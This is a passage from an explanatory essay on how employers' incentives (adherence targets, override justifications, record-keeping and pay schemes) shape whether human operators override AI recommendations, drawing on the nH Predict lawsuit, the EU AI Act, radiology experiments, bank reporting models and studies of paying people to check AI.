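The best-known example of an adherence target comes from American health insurance. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, owns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need after an illness or injury by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, dates the target to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor thought. The newsletter is critical of insurers, and its account of the target also relies on the company's internal documents.

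On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient separately, almost any extension would exceed it. They may instead have applied it to the average over a caseload, which would allow a few extensions. An employee with 100 patients projected to stay 20 days each could then add 20 days in total, or five extra days each for four patients. Giving a fifth patient the same extension would put her over the limit, however strong the case, unless she sent another patient home early.

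Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for further care for nearly a year, until he died. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

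The 90% covers only denials that patients challenged, so it isn't the tool's error rate, though many people have quoted it as that. Patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so unchallenged denials may have been right more often. The 0.2% matters more for the staff. If it is correct, and patients challenge wrong denials about as rarely as any others, only two wrong denials in a thousand come back to the person who made them. Even an employee who lost 1,000 each time that happened would have an F of only 2. Almost any penalty for missing the target would then exceed F, so she would follow the projection even when she was certain it was too short.

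UnitedHealth disputes the allegations. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, said nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and is not used to make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said coverage depends on the federal Medicare agency's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Even if that is true, a target tied to the projection would still give staff a reason to apply those criteria strictly.

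The court has not decided whether the target existed or whether it deprived anybody of care. In February 2025, it dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's (*Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*).

The plaintiffs then asked for internal documents, including evidence of how naviHealth rewarded staff for using the tool. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court refused the request about employee incentives, but Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. The court may have refused the request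 in one category and allowed similar records in another. The evaluations and pay records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the tool's projections.

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action and said it should be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). On 1 September 2026, she extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told both sides to propose changes to the other dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order of 18 September, so the later dates may have moved.

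### When to give a recommendation at all

Kentucky's judges changed their decisions even though they learned little that was new. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this can happen because a judge suffers an extra loss if she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The recommendation therefore changes her preferences as well as her beliefs.

In their simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each see half of the evidence as a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The defendant will offend or fail to appear if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half and release otherwise. Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant is as bad as releasing a dangerous one, and that the extra loss applies whichever way the judge departs from the recommendation. She then decides the following shares of cases wrongly.

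| Recommendations | Extra loss for a mistake made against one | Cases decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% |
| In every case | none | 12.5% |
| In every case | equal to the two ordinary losses combined | 15.6% |
| In every case | so large that she always follows | 25% |
| Only when the algorithm's number is below ¼ or above ¾ | so large that she always follows | 12.5% |

If the judge always follows the algorithm, her own half of the evidence goes unused and the court makes exactly the algorithm's mistakes. She would do just as well deciding alone. If the algorithm gives no recommendation in the middle half of cases, she makes half as many mistakes, even though she still follows every recommendation she gets. The cases without a recommendation are those in which the algorithm's evidence is least informative and her own is most useful.

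McLaughlin and Spiess prove a more general version of this result. If the algorithm can give a neutral "don't know", there is always a way of giving recommendations that does at least as well as the better of the judge alone and the algorithm alone. They cite a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose designers trained it to say "don't know". The proof assumes that a judge suffers no extra loss after a "don't know". In a real court, people might treat that answer as a warning sign and blame the judge for releasing the defendant anyway.

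They also consider tools that display a risk score instead of a recommendation. A doctor who sees a high score may treat it as an instruction to order a test. Hiding mid-range scores removes information, which would harm a doctor who felt no pressure to comply. But a doctor who does feel pressure can gain more from being free to use her own judgment than she loses by not seeing the score. The employer therefore needs a rough idea of how strong the pressure is before hiding any scores.

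When a tool must recommend either jail or release, and a judge fears being wrong more after a recommendation to jail than after one to release, the model implies that the tool should recommend jail less often than it otherwise would. McLaughlin and Spiess establish this only for small extra losses and under further assumptions about the evidence. An employer could avoid the problem more directly by removing whatever rule causes the extra loss, although it has less power over newspapers and voters.

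### The case for making overrides cost something

An employer can reply that overriding should not be easy, because discretion allows for carelessness and prejudice as well as knowledge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. Albright cites earlier research suggesting that officials may respond to the same algorithm differently depending on a person's age or socioeconomic status. People with the same record should not get different bail because they had different judges, and an insurer should treat customers with the same water damage alike. Having to give a reason can also make operators consider whether they have one before they override.

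Kentucky's legislature had another motive, since it disagreed with judges about how strict bail should be. About 90% of cases scored as low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of all defendants without demanding money. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, but it set the cutoff at 14. The points system ranks defendants by risk but doesn't determine where the cutoff should be, so the recommendation reflected a policy choice as well as a prediction.

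McLaughlin and Spiess's theorem about the extra loss is a limited argument against such rules, because they assume that the judge and the principal otherwise care equally about each kind of mistake. That assumption fails when a legislature thinks judges jail too many people, or when a bank's loan manager turns down good applicants out of prejudice. In such cases, raising the operator's threshold may bring her decisions closer to what the principal wants.

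That defence works better for rules that require a reason for each override than for adherence targets. If somebody reads the reason, they can at least distinguish an employee who has seen something the software missed from one who is guessing. An adherence target counts every override the same way, whether the extra week went to a patient who fell on Tuesday or to one whose family complained loudly.

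Staff who consistently follow recommendations also repeat any mistakes in them. Albright describes a study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined cases where somebody had miscalculated the punishment recommended by sentencing guidelines. They found that the error affected the sentence. An employer who wants consistent decisions therefore has a strong reason to check the recommendations before making them harder to reject.

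### The right to override under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output. Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

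These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for placing the duty to make people aware of the bias only on the provider. The bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and psychological research traces it partly to motivation and organisation, which the provider does not control.

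Awareness would also do little for an operator who already knows the recommendation is wrong. Suppose an asylum caseworker has the training, the authority and a "reject" button. Her office requires ten decisions a day and a two-page justification for each rejection, which takes her an hour to write. She is free to reject any recommendation, but if she rejects three in a day she will miss her quota. Her authority makes an override possible but does not change k in the formula.

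Neither article mentions quotas, adherence targets or requirements that staff justify only their overrides. A lawyer might argue that staff who face discipline for using their authority do not really have it, but a court would have to accept that reading. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. An employer's rules are easier to examine, because an inspector can read a caseworker's quota and time how long the justification takes to write without knowing why the caseworker accepted a recommendation.

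## Records written to protect the writer

An operator who has to justify an override in writing may be writing both for the colleague who handles the case next and needs her findings, and for a lawyer, inspector or manager who might open the file years later because something went wrong. *Defensive documentation* is record-keeping beyond what the work needs, done mainly to protect the writer from later blame.

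Other records are useful for care, audit or learning even if nobody ever complains. If a radiologist writes that a shadow on the left lung is an old scar, unchanged since 2023, the next doctor won't order another scan. A manager can use a log of accepted and rejected recommendations to check whether staff followed the procedure. The developer can correct the system using a collection of scans on which the AI mistook scars for tumours. The radiologist's note may also protect her in court, but that doesn't make it less useful for care.

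A rough test of a radiologist's note is whether she would have written something different about a different patient. "AI output reviewed and considered together with the full clinical picture" could be written about any scan, so readers learn nothing from it about the scan in question.

### How a stored AI output changes the note

When a radiologist working without AI misses a small tumour, experts can argue from the scan and her report about whether she should have seen it. If an AI system flagged the tumour and the hospital stored its output, the file also contains a dated warning that she rejected, which the patient's lawyer can show to a jury. Mock jurors are harsher on a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning.

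Her note answers that warning, but she has to write it before she knows which cases will go wrong. So she has a reason to write one every time she disagrees with the AI, and to mention every possibility somebody might later accuse her of overlooking. An extra sentence takes a few seconds, while leaving out a detail that turns out to matter could lose her a lawsuit.

Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, report that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the images in their archives. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with the AI's false alarms. Parikh and Lexa believe that this slows radiologists down and causes resentment, but they give no measurements of either.

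The extra sentences also make the useful ones harder to find. Suppose 5 scans in 100 show a problem that the patient's own doctor must follow up. A radiologist who mentions a possible concern only when she is worried might do so in 8 reports, including 4 of the 5 that matter. A doctor with time to follow up 8 warnings would find those 4 problems. If the radiologist instead mentions a concern in 60 reports to protect herself, she may cover all 5, but only one warning in 12 is worth following up, and the same doctor would find fewer than one real problem on average. The radiologist is still safer this way, because no patient can accuse her of failing to mention the problem.

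### When radiologists expected the AI's answer to stay on file

A stored AI output can affect the decision as well as the note. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

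The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they received answers of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen these answers and made 12 of them wrong, with 8 false alarms and 4 false all-clears. Before one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would be saved, and before another that they would not be. In the last session, they again said that the results would be saved, and the supposed AI drew a box around any area it found suspicious.

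The researchers excluded one radiologist who did not fully believe the cover story and had not noticed the difference between saving and deleting. The results below come from the remaining five.

| Session | Needless follow-ups on the 8 false alarms | Missed cancers on the 4 false all-clears |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
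| AI results kept, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

When the radiologists expected the AI's results to stay on file, they ordered needless follow-ups 5.5 percentage points more often (P = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.13). The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* presents both increases as findings. In the same article, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that a radiologist may have been right to disagree with the AI a hundred times, but the one mistake is in the patient's file and somebody can use it against her. In the formula, keeping the output raises O, the radiologist's loss from overriding a correct recommendation.

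The evidence is thin. Five radiologists judging 8 false alarms each make 40 decisions per session, so the 5.5 points amount to about two decisions. Wrong answers from the AI had a much larger effect than the prospect of a permanent record. False alarms raised needless follow-ups by 29 points even when the radiologists expected the results not to be kept. Bernstein and colleagues stress that nobody in the study could be sued. The effect of keeping a record might be larger in a hospital, where radiologists can be sued, or it might fade as they stop thinking about what the archive contains.

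A hospital could respond by deleting the AI's output, but that would make the AI's failures harder to detect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model, already in clinical use, that scored only 0.63 in an outside evaluation, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Somebody has to compare the model's outputs with patients' outcomes to discover such a failure. Deletion would also deprive an injured patient of evidence. Drawing a box avoids both problems, and radiologists with the box missed fewer cancers than they did when the AI's results stayed on file without one (P = 0.04). But the box session always came last, so practice may have helped.

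### Whether a second reading is care or display

Another way to protect the radiologist is to change what the file shows about how she worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* is the preprint of an experiment that Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that would worsen any bleeding in the brain, so they order a CT scan first. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug, suffers irreversible brain damage and sues.

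In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist reads it before and after seeing the flag, and reaches the same wrong conclusion both times. As in the team's earlier experiment, participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance (P = 0.0002). The lower figure is close to the 56% found in the earlier experiment for a radiologist working without AI (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

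The second reading did not help this patient, whose injury is identical in both versions. That does not make the participants unreasonable, because the duty of care concerns how a doctor worked. A radiologist who forms her own view and then returns to the scan after a warning has taken more trouble than one who dismisses the warning after a single look. Participants could also have concluded that she had two chances to see the bleed and missed it both times. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore the reasons for the effect. The study also can't separate the effect of the number of readings from that of their order, since no group judged a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the flag.

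In a real hospital, the second reading counts as care if it can change the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that clinicians should form hypotheses before they consult an AI system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and verify any disagreement. No study in the review tested this framework. The chest X-ray experiment gives some reason to expect a benefit, because the radiologists missed very few of the four cancers when they read without AI. At least the AI can't influence a diagnosis written down before its answer appears. But the unaided session took place at least a month before the others, so the experiment can't show whether a radiologist who writes "cancer" and then sees the AI's answer of "normal" would keep her first answer.

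The second reading could also be done just for show. A radiologist with a long list of scans could glance at each for ten seconds, enter "no bleed", look at the AI's output and enter "no bleed" again. Her file would look as good to a jury as that of a colleague who had studied each scan for five minutes. Her hospital could tell the two radiologists apart by checking how long their first readings take and how often they change one after the AI has correctly contradicted it. If radiologists almost never change their readings in those cases, the second reading is protecting them without helping patients.

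Reading every scan twice also takes time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% compared with standard double reading. Reading every scan a second time to satisfy a future jury would use up some of that saving.

Even a second reading done for show could help some patients by making radiologists less afraid to dismiss false alarms. Baird told Penn State that this fear causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. Suppose a radiologist's O falls from 75 to 53, in line with the verdicts, and her F is 10. She reads every scan twice whatever she decides, so the second reading adds no friction to overriding, and her override threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.84. She would still follow up an alarm she thought was 80% likely to be false.

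### When reports stop informing

Banks have had a similar problem for much longer. An American bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must send a *suspicious activity report* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which forwards it to law enforcement. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models the effects of penalizing only missed reports.

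In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the money is being laundered. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank filed one. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report.

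In an invented example, one transfer in ten is laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 transfers, the signal correctly flags 90 of the 100 dirty ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 clean ones. If the bank reports only these 180, half of its reports are right. The other 820 transfers include 10 dirty ones, or 1.2%. In the same example, monitoring a transfer costs $50, a report costs $100, and the government's chance of uncovering the truth about a transfer equals the chance that it is dirty, given what the government knows. That chance is 50% for a reported transfer and 1.2% for an unreported one.

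If the bank doesn't report a transfer that looks clean, it pays the fine only when the transfer is dirty (a 1.2% chance) and the government finds out (also 1.2%). Once the fine exceeds about $672,000, the expected fine is more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports every transfer.

| Fine for an unreported case | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Share of reports that are right | Successful prosecutions |
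|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 |
| $62,000 to $672,000 | 180 | 50% | 45 |
| Above $672,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 |

A fine below about $62,000 is too small to sustain careful monitoring. If the fine is above $672,000, the bank reports every transfer and pays for 1,000 reports. These don't help the government identify launderers, so it prosecutes no more of them than it would with no fines and no reports.

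Takáts recommends lower fines or a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. A fee can help because banks report selectively only when reports are fairly expensive. In the example, if software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $5, the bank would report everything at any fine above about $34,000 but would not monitor at all unless the fine reached about $46,000, so no fine would produce selective reports. Hospitals could face the same difficulty if AI tools draft a page of justification in seconds, since the effort of writing is one of the few things that keeps defensive notes short.

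Some evidence suggests that American banks reached this point. FinCEN's fines for neglected reporting rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But these are national totals, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as new priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

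Evidence from Italy points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential supervisory data and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authority then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The model can still explain this, because a bank that had been monitoring too little would file more good reports under moderate pressure. But this flexibility makes the model hard to test unless somebody knows how much pressure is too much.

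Unlike a bank filing a report in Takáts's model, a radiologist can explain in her note what she saw. A note such as "Old scar, unchanged since 2023" stays useful however many others she writes, as long as somebody has time to find it.

### Notes about reports that a bank did not file

Banks also write notes to defend their decisions not to report. Suppose a bank's monitoring software flags a transfer, and an analyst is certain it is innocent. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that a suspicious activity report takes between half an hour and three hours to complete. If this one would take an hour and a half, and her employer expects a two-hour memo whenever she closes a case without filing, she would save half an hour by reporting the customer anyway.

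FinCEN (2025) and four other American financial regulators said in a joint statement on 9 October that the law contains no requirement or expectation that a bank document a decision not to file. They added that if a bank chooses to do so, a short statement will usually be enough, though it may want to write more about a complex investigation. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* reports that US Treasury Undersecretary Hurley had acknowledged the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for such decisions.

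The regulators had never required these notes, though FinCEN had encouraged them in 2006. The same statement describes another suggestion that people mistook for a requirement. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to believe that banks had to review the customer separately after each report. Banks have a reason to treat suggestions as requirements. Skipping an optional precaution saves some time, but a bank that later misses a launderer will have to explain why it didn't do what its competitors did.

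The October statement changed no rules. It can shorten the analyst's memo, which reduces k, but a bank that misses a launderer still faces a fine. In April 2026, FinCEN also proposed changing how regulators judge banks' whole compliance programs. According to The National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN acknowledges in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. If examiners apply that principle, banks should have less reason to report everything. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) still described the overhaul as a proposal on 23 October and reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

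### The case for writing reasons down

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), advises doctors who depart from an AI system's recommendation to document their rationale and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. It also advises doctors who follow the recommendation to be prepared to explain why, because simply following it may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The guidance is not binding, as JD Supra points out, but the FSMB represents the American boards that license and discipline doctors.

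The Federation of State Medical Boards wants doctors to record how they used the AI's output whether they follow it or override it, but it specifically asks for a written rationale only when they disagree, which makes overriding more work. It also says that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the recommendation would not have upheld the standard of care. A doctor could copy that reason into every note, and the next doctor would learn nothing about the patient from it.

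The strongest argument for recording reasons is that it makes disagreement visible. Suppose ten radiologists each reject a few of an AI system's alarms every week. Each may think she has seen an odd case. If their notes show that old scars triggered most of the rejected alarms, the hospital has found a fault and can ask the developer to correct it. A note also helps the doctor who sees the patient next, and it preserves a radiologist's good reason for rejecting an alarm, which she would struggle to remember three years later.

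Software can require operators to fill in a reason for each override. Answers from a drop-down list are easy to count, but an operator in a hurry will choose the first one that closes the window. If she has to type an answer, she can enter a single word. Either way, the hospital can report that staff gave a reason for 100% of overrides. Options such as "old finding, unchanged" are more useful than "clinical judgment", which applies to nearly every override.

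How the answers are used matters as much as the wording. A radiologist who selects "AI mistook a scar for a tumour" has a reason to be accurate next time if the developer later corrects the fault. But if her supervisor calls her whenever she selects it, she will learn to choose an option that avoids the call, even if it is less accurate.

### Three rules for 120 cases a day

Suppose an operator decides 120 cases in an eight-hour day, overrides the AI in 6 of them, and needs 90 seconds to write a note. Her employer could require a note on every case, on overrides only, or on a random tenth of all cases.

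| Notes required on | Notes a day | Time | Overrides explained | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 120 | 3 hours | 6 | stock phrases |
| Overrides only | 6 | 9 minutes | 6 | accepting the recommendation |
| A random tenth | 12 | 18 minutes | 0.6 on average | having a reason for any decision |

Requiring a note on every case does not raise the operator's threshold for overriding the tool, but it leaves her only two and a half of her four minutes per case to read the file and decide. The easiest way to get the time back is to paste the same sentence into all 120 notes. Her supervisor is unlikely to notice, because ten operators would produce 1,200 notes a day, which would take more than six and a half hours to read at 20 seconds each.

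Requiring notes only on overrides is the quickest rule to follow, and it records every open disagreement. However, the operator saves 90 seconds each time she accepts a recommendation she doubts. As she overrides less often to save time, her employer may conclude that the AI is improving. The rule also leaves her 114 acceptances unexplained, so if three of them were wrong, the notes won't show why she accepted them.

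If she has to explain a random tenth of her cases, the extra work is the same on average whether she accepts or overrides. The software should select each case only after she has decided, since otherwise she could save her effort for the cases she knew she would have to explain. However, this rule captures only about three overrides in a five-day week. Sampling a quarter of all cases would capture seven or eight, but the notes would take 45 minutes a day. An employer might sample overrides more heavily than acceptances, but that would bring back some of the incentive to accept.

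An operator whose case comes up can still invent a reason after deciding. But with 12 notes a day, her supervisor has time to open a few files and check whether the reasons fit.

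## Paying people to check an AI that is seldom wrong

Suppose an AI system is wrong in one case out of a hundred, and a supervisor opens a dozen of an operator's files each day to see whether she has checked its recommendations. The supervisor will find no mistakes on almost nine days out of ten, even if the operator accepted every recommendation without checking it. An employer that wants her to read the files has to make the effort worthwhile for her, and this gets more expensive as the AI improves.

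Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox* in a 2025 paper. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they argue that a firm may refuse to pay for checking even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results. The firm may instead delay adopting the AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

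### Why pay for accuracy stops working

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) works out how the cost of checking depends on the AI's error rate. The AI's answer is wrong with probability p. The operator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e). If the AI is wrong, she notices and corrects the mistake with probability q(e). (In the override threshold, q stood for her doubt about a case.) The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and she misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer cannot see her effort and pays her according to whether her answers are right.

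In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. An operator who makes an effort of 0.5 catches half of the AI's mistakes, at a cost to herself of 0.125 per case. If the employer pays R for each right answer, she can expect

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and her costs at the rate e, so she stops at e = Rp. To keep her effort at 0.5, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p.

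| AI error rate | Reward per right answer | Expected pay per case | AI errors caught per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 |

If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, an operator who never looks at a file still earns 49.50 per case on average. An operator who catches half of the AI's mistakes earns 49.75. The employer therefore pays 49.50 per case for the AI's work in order to offer the operator an extra 0.25 for catching those mistakes.

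Yin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each right answer, and workers care only about their average pay, expected pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks don't reduce this expense, because an employer that verifies only one answer in ten has to make the reward ten times larger.

Under every other payment rule that depends only on accuracy, including prizes for a high score and payments for agreeing with other workers, expected pay still grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is much slower. For workers who care only about average pay, the minimum expected pay rises with the logarithm of 1/p. It doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the cost of the linear scheme rises tenfold.

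The proof of this second result requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, so an employer that knows p can, in theory, avoid the result. At an error rate of 1%, a prize of 82 for every batch of 100 cases with no mistakes would also sustain an effort of 0.5, and expected pay would be only about 0.50 per case. But to award the prize, the employer would have to check whether all 100 answers were right, which is the work it hired the operator to do.

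A fine would cost the employer even less. If the employer paid 0.375 per case and deducted 50 for every wrong answer, the operator would again choose an effort of 0.5. She would lose an average of 0.25 per case in fines and keep just enough to compensate for her effort. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that pay can't fall below zero. That assumption is realistic, because a single missed error would cost her the pay for 133 cases.

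### Planting errors for people to find

Yin and colleagues propose planting a small share of cases in which the correct answer is known and the AI's output is deliberately wrong. The operator earns a bonus for each of these *sentinel cases* she corrects. She knows how many there are and how large the bonus is, but not which cases they are.

If a share ρ of cases contain planted errors and she earns a bonus b for each one she catches, each unit of effort adds ρb to her expected bonus per case. In the simple case above, she chooses e = ρb, which no longer depends on p. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong once in ten cases or once in a thousand. She catches half of the planted errors, so her expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per case.

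Data-labelling firms already use something similar. Yin and colleagues note that labelling systems often include "gold" items, which are audited to screen workers and decide bonuses or penalties. But if the AI is right on 99% of the gold items, a worker can score 99% by copying it. Sentinel cases avoid this problem because copying the AI on them always gives the wrong answer.

The evidence that the scheme saves money comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues applied it to survey data on political messages and to data on proteins. They report that it reached the same statistical precision as other methods for about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. Both simulations used computer-generated workers who behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the results can't show how real operators would respond.

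As the AI improves, the bonus per case stays constant, so the bonus per useful correction rises. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are planted sentinel cases and 950 are ordinary. At an error rate of 1%, the operator catches about 5 real mistakes and earns 250 in bonuses, or about 53 for each one caught. At 0.1%, she catches about one real mistake in every 2,000 cases, and each one costs the employer 526. Sentinel cases make checking affordable, but the employer still has to decide whether the remaining mistakes are serious enough to justify it.

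Operators may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Suppose that four out of five planted errors are obvious at a glance. The operator collects the bonuses for those without effort. Only about one in a hundred of the remaining cases contains a planted error, so her effort on them falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Her employer sees her success rate on planted errors rise from 50% to 82%, while her success rate on real errors drops to 10%.

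Yin and colleagues suggest making the planted errors convincing by reusing mistakes that the AI really made and somebody corrected. There may be too few of these, though. At an error rate of 1%, operators who catch half of the mistakes provide about 5 corrected ones per 1,000 cases, while the scheme above needs 50. A firm with ten operators could get enough by showing each mistake once to every operator, but a smaller firm would have to alter correct outputs as well. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two methods.

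Planted errors can be dangerous in live work. If the operator misses half of the 50 planted errors, the employer must withdraw 25 wrong outputs before anyone acts on them. At an AI error rate of 1%, she also misses about 5 real errors. If the employer failed to withdraw one in five of the planted errors she missed, another 5 errors would get through, about as many as the AI's own. A hospital could avoid this by planting scans of patients whose treatment has already ended.

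Another assumption of the model is that an operator never changes a right answer to a wrong one. This matters when there are only two answers, such as paying a claim or refusing it. An operator who overrode every recommendation would correct every sentinel case without reading anything, and would earn 0.50 per case instead of 0.25 for honest checking. The employer could prevent this by adding cases in which the AI is known to be right and paying the bonus only to operators who leave most of them unchanged.

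Even an honest operator may come to distrust the system. If 5% of cases are planted errors, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time appears to be wrong about 6% of the time. Seeing those errors could cause algorithm aversion. The operator knows most of the errors she finds are planted and could allow for this, but no study here tested whether people do.

### What happened when researchers paid people to think for themselves

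In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with real people to test another way of paying for effort. They note that accepting an AI's answer takes no work. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and working out the answer feels like losing 1.2 pence. That effort cancels out a fifth of the reward, so a person who would be right 80% of the time will still accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65% of the time. In their model, a bonus of 1.5 pence for each correct answer she works out herself would remove this bias.

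In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or sorted the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had sorted the photograph themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was targeted: they could earn an extra 6 pence for sorting a photograph correctly themselves only when the AI's confidence was low.

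| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers on photographs where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

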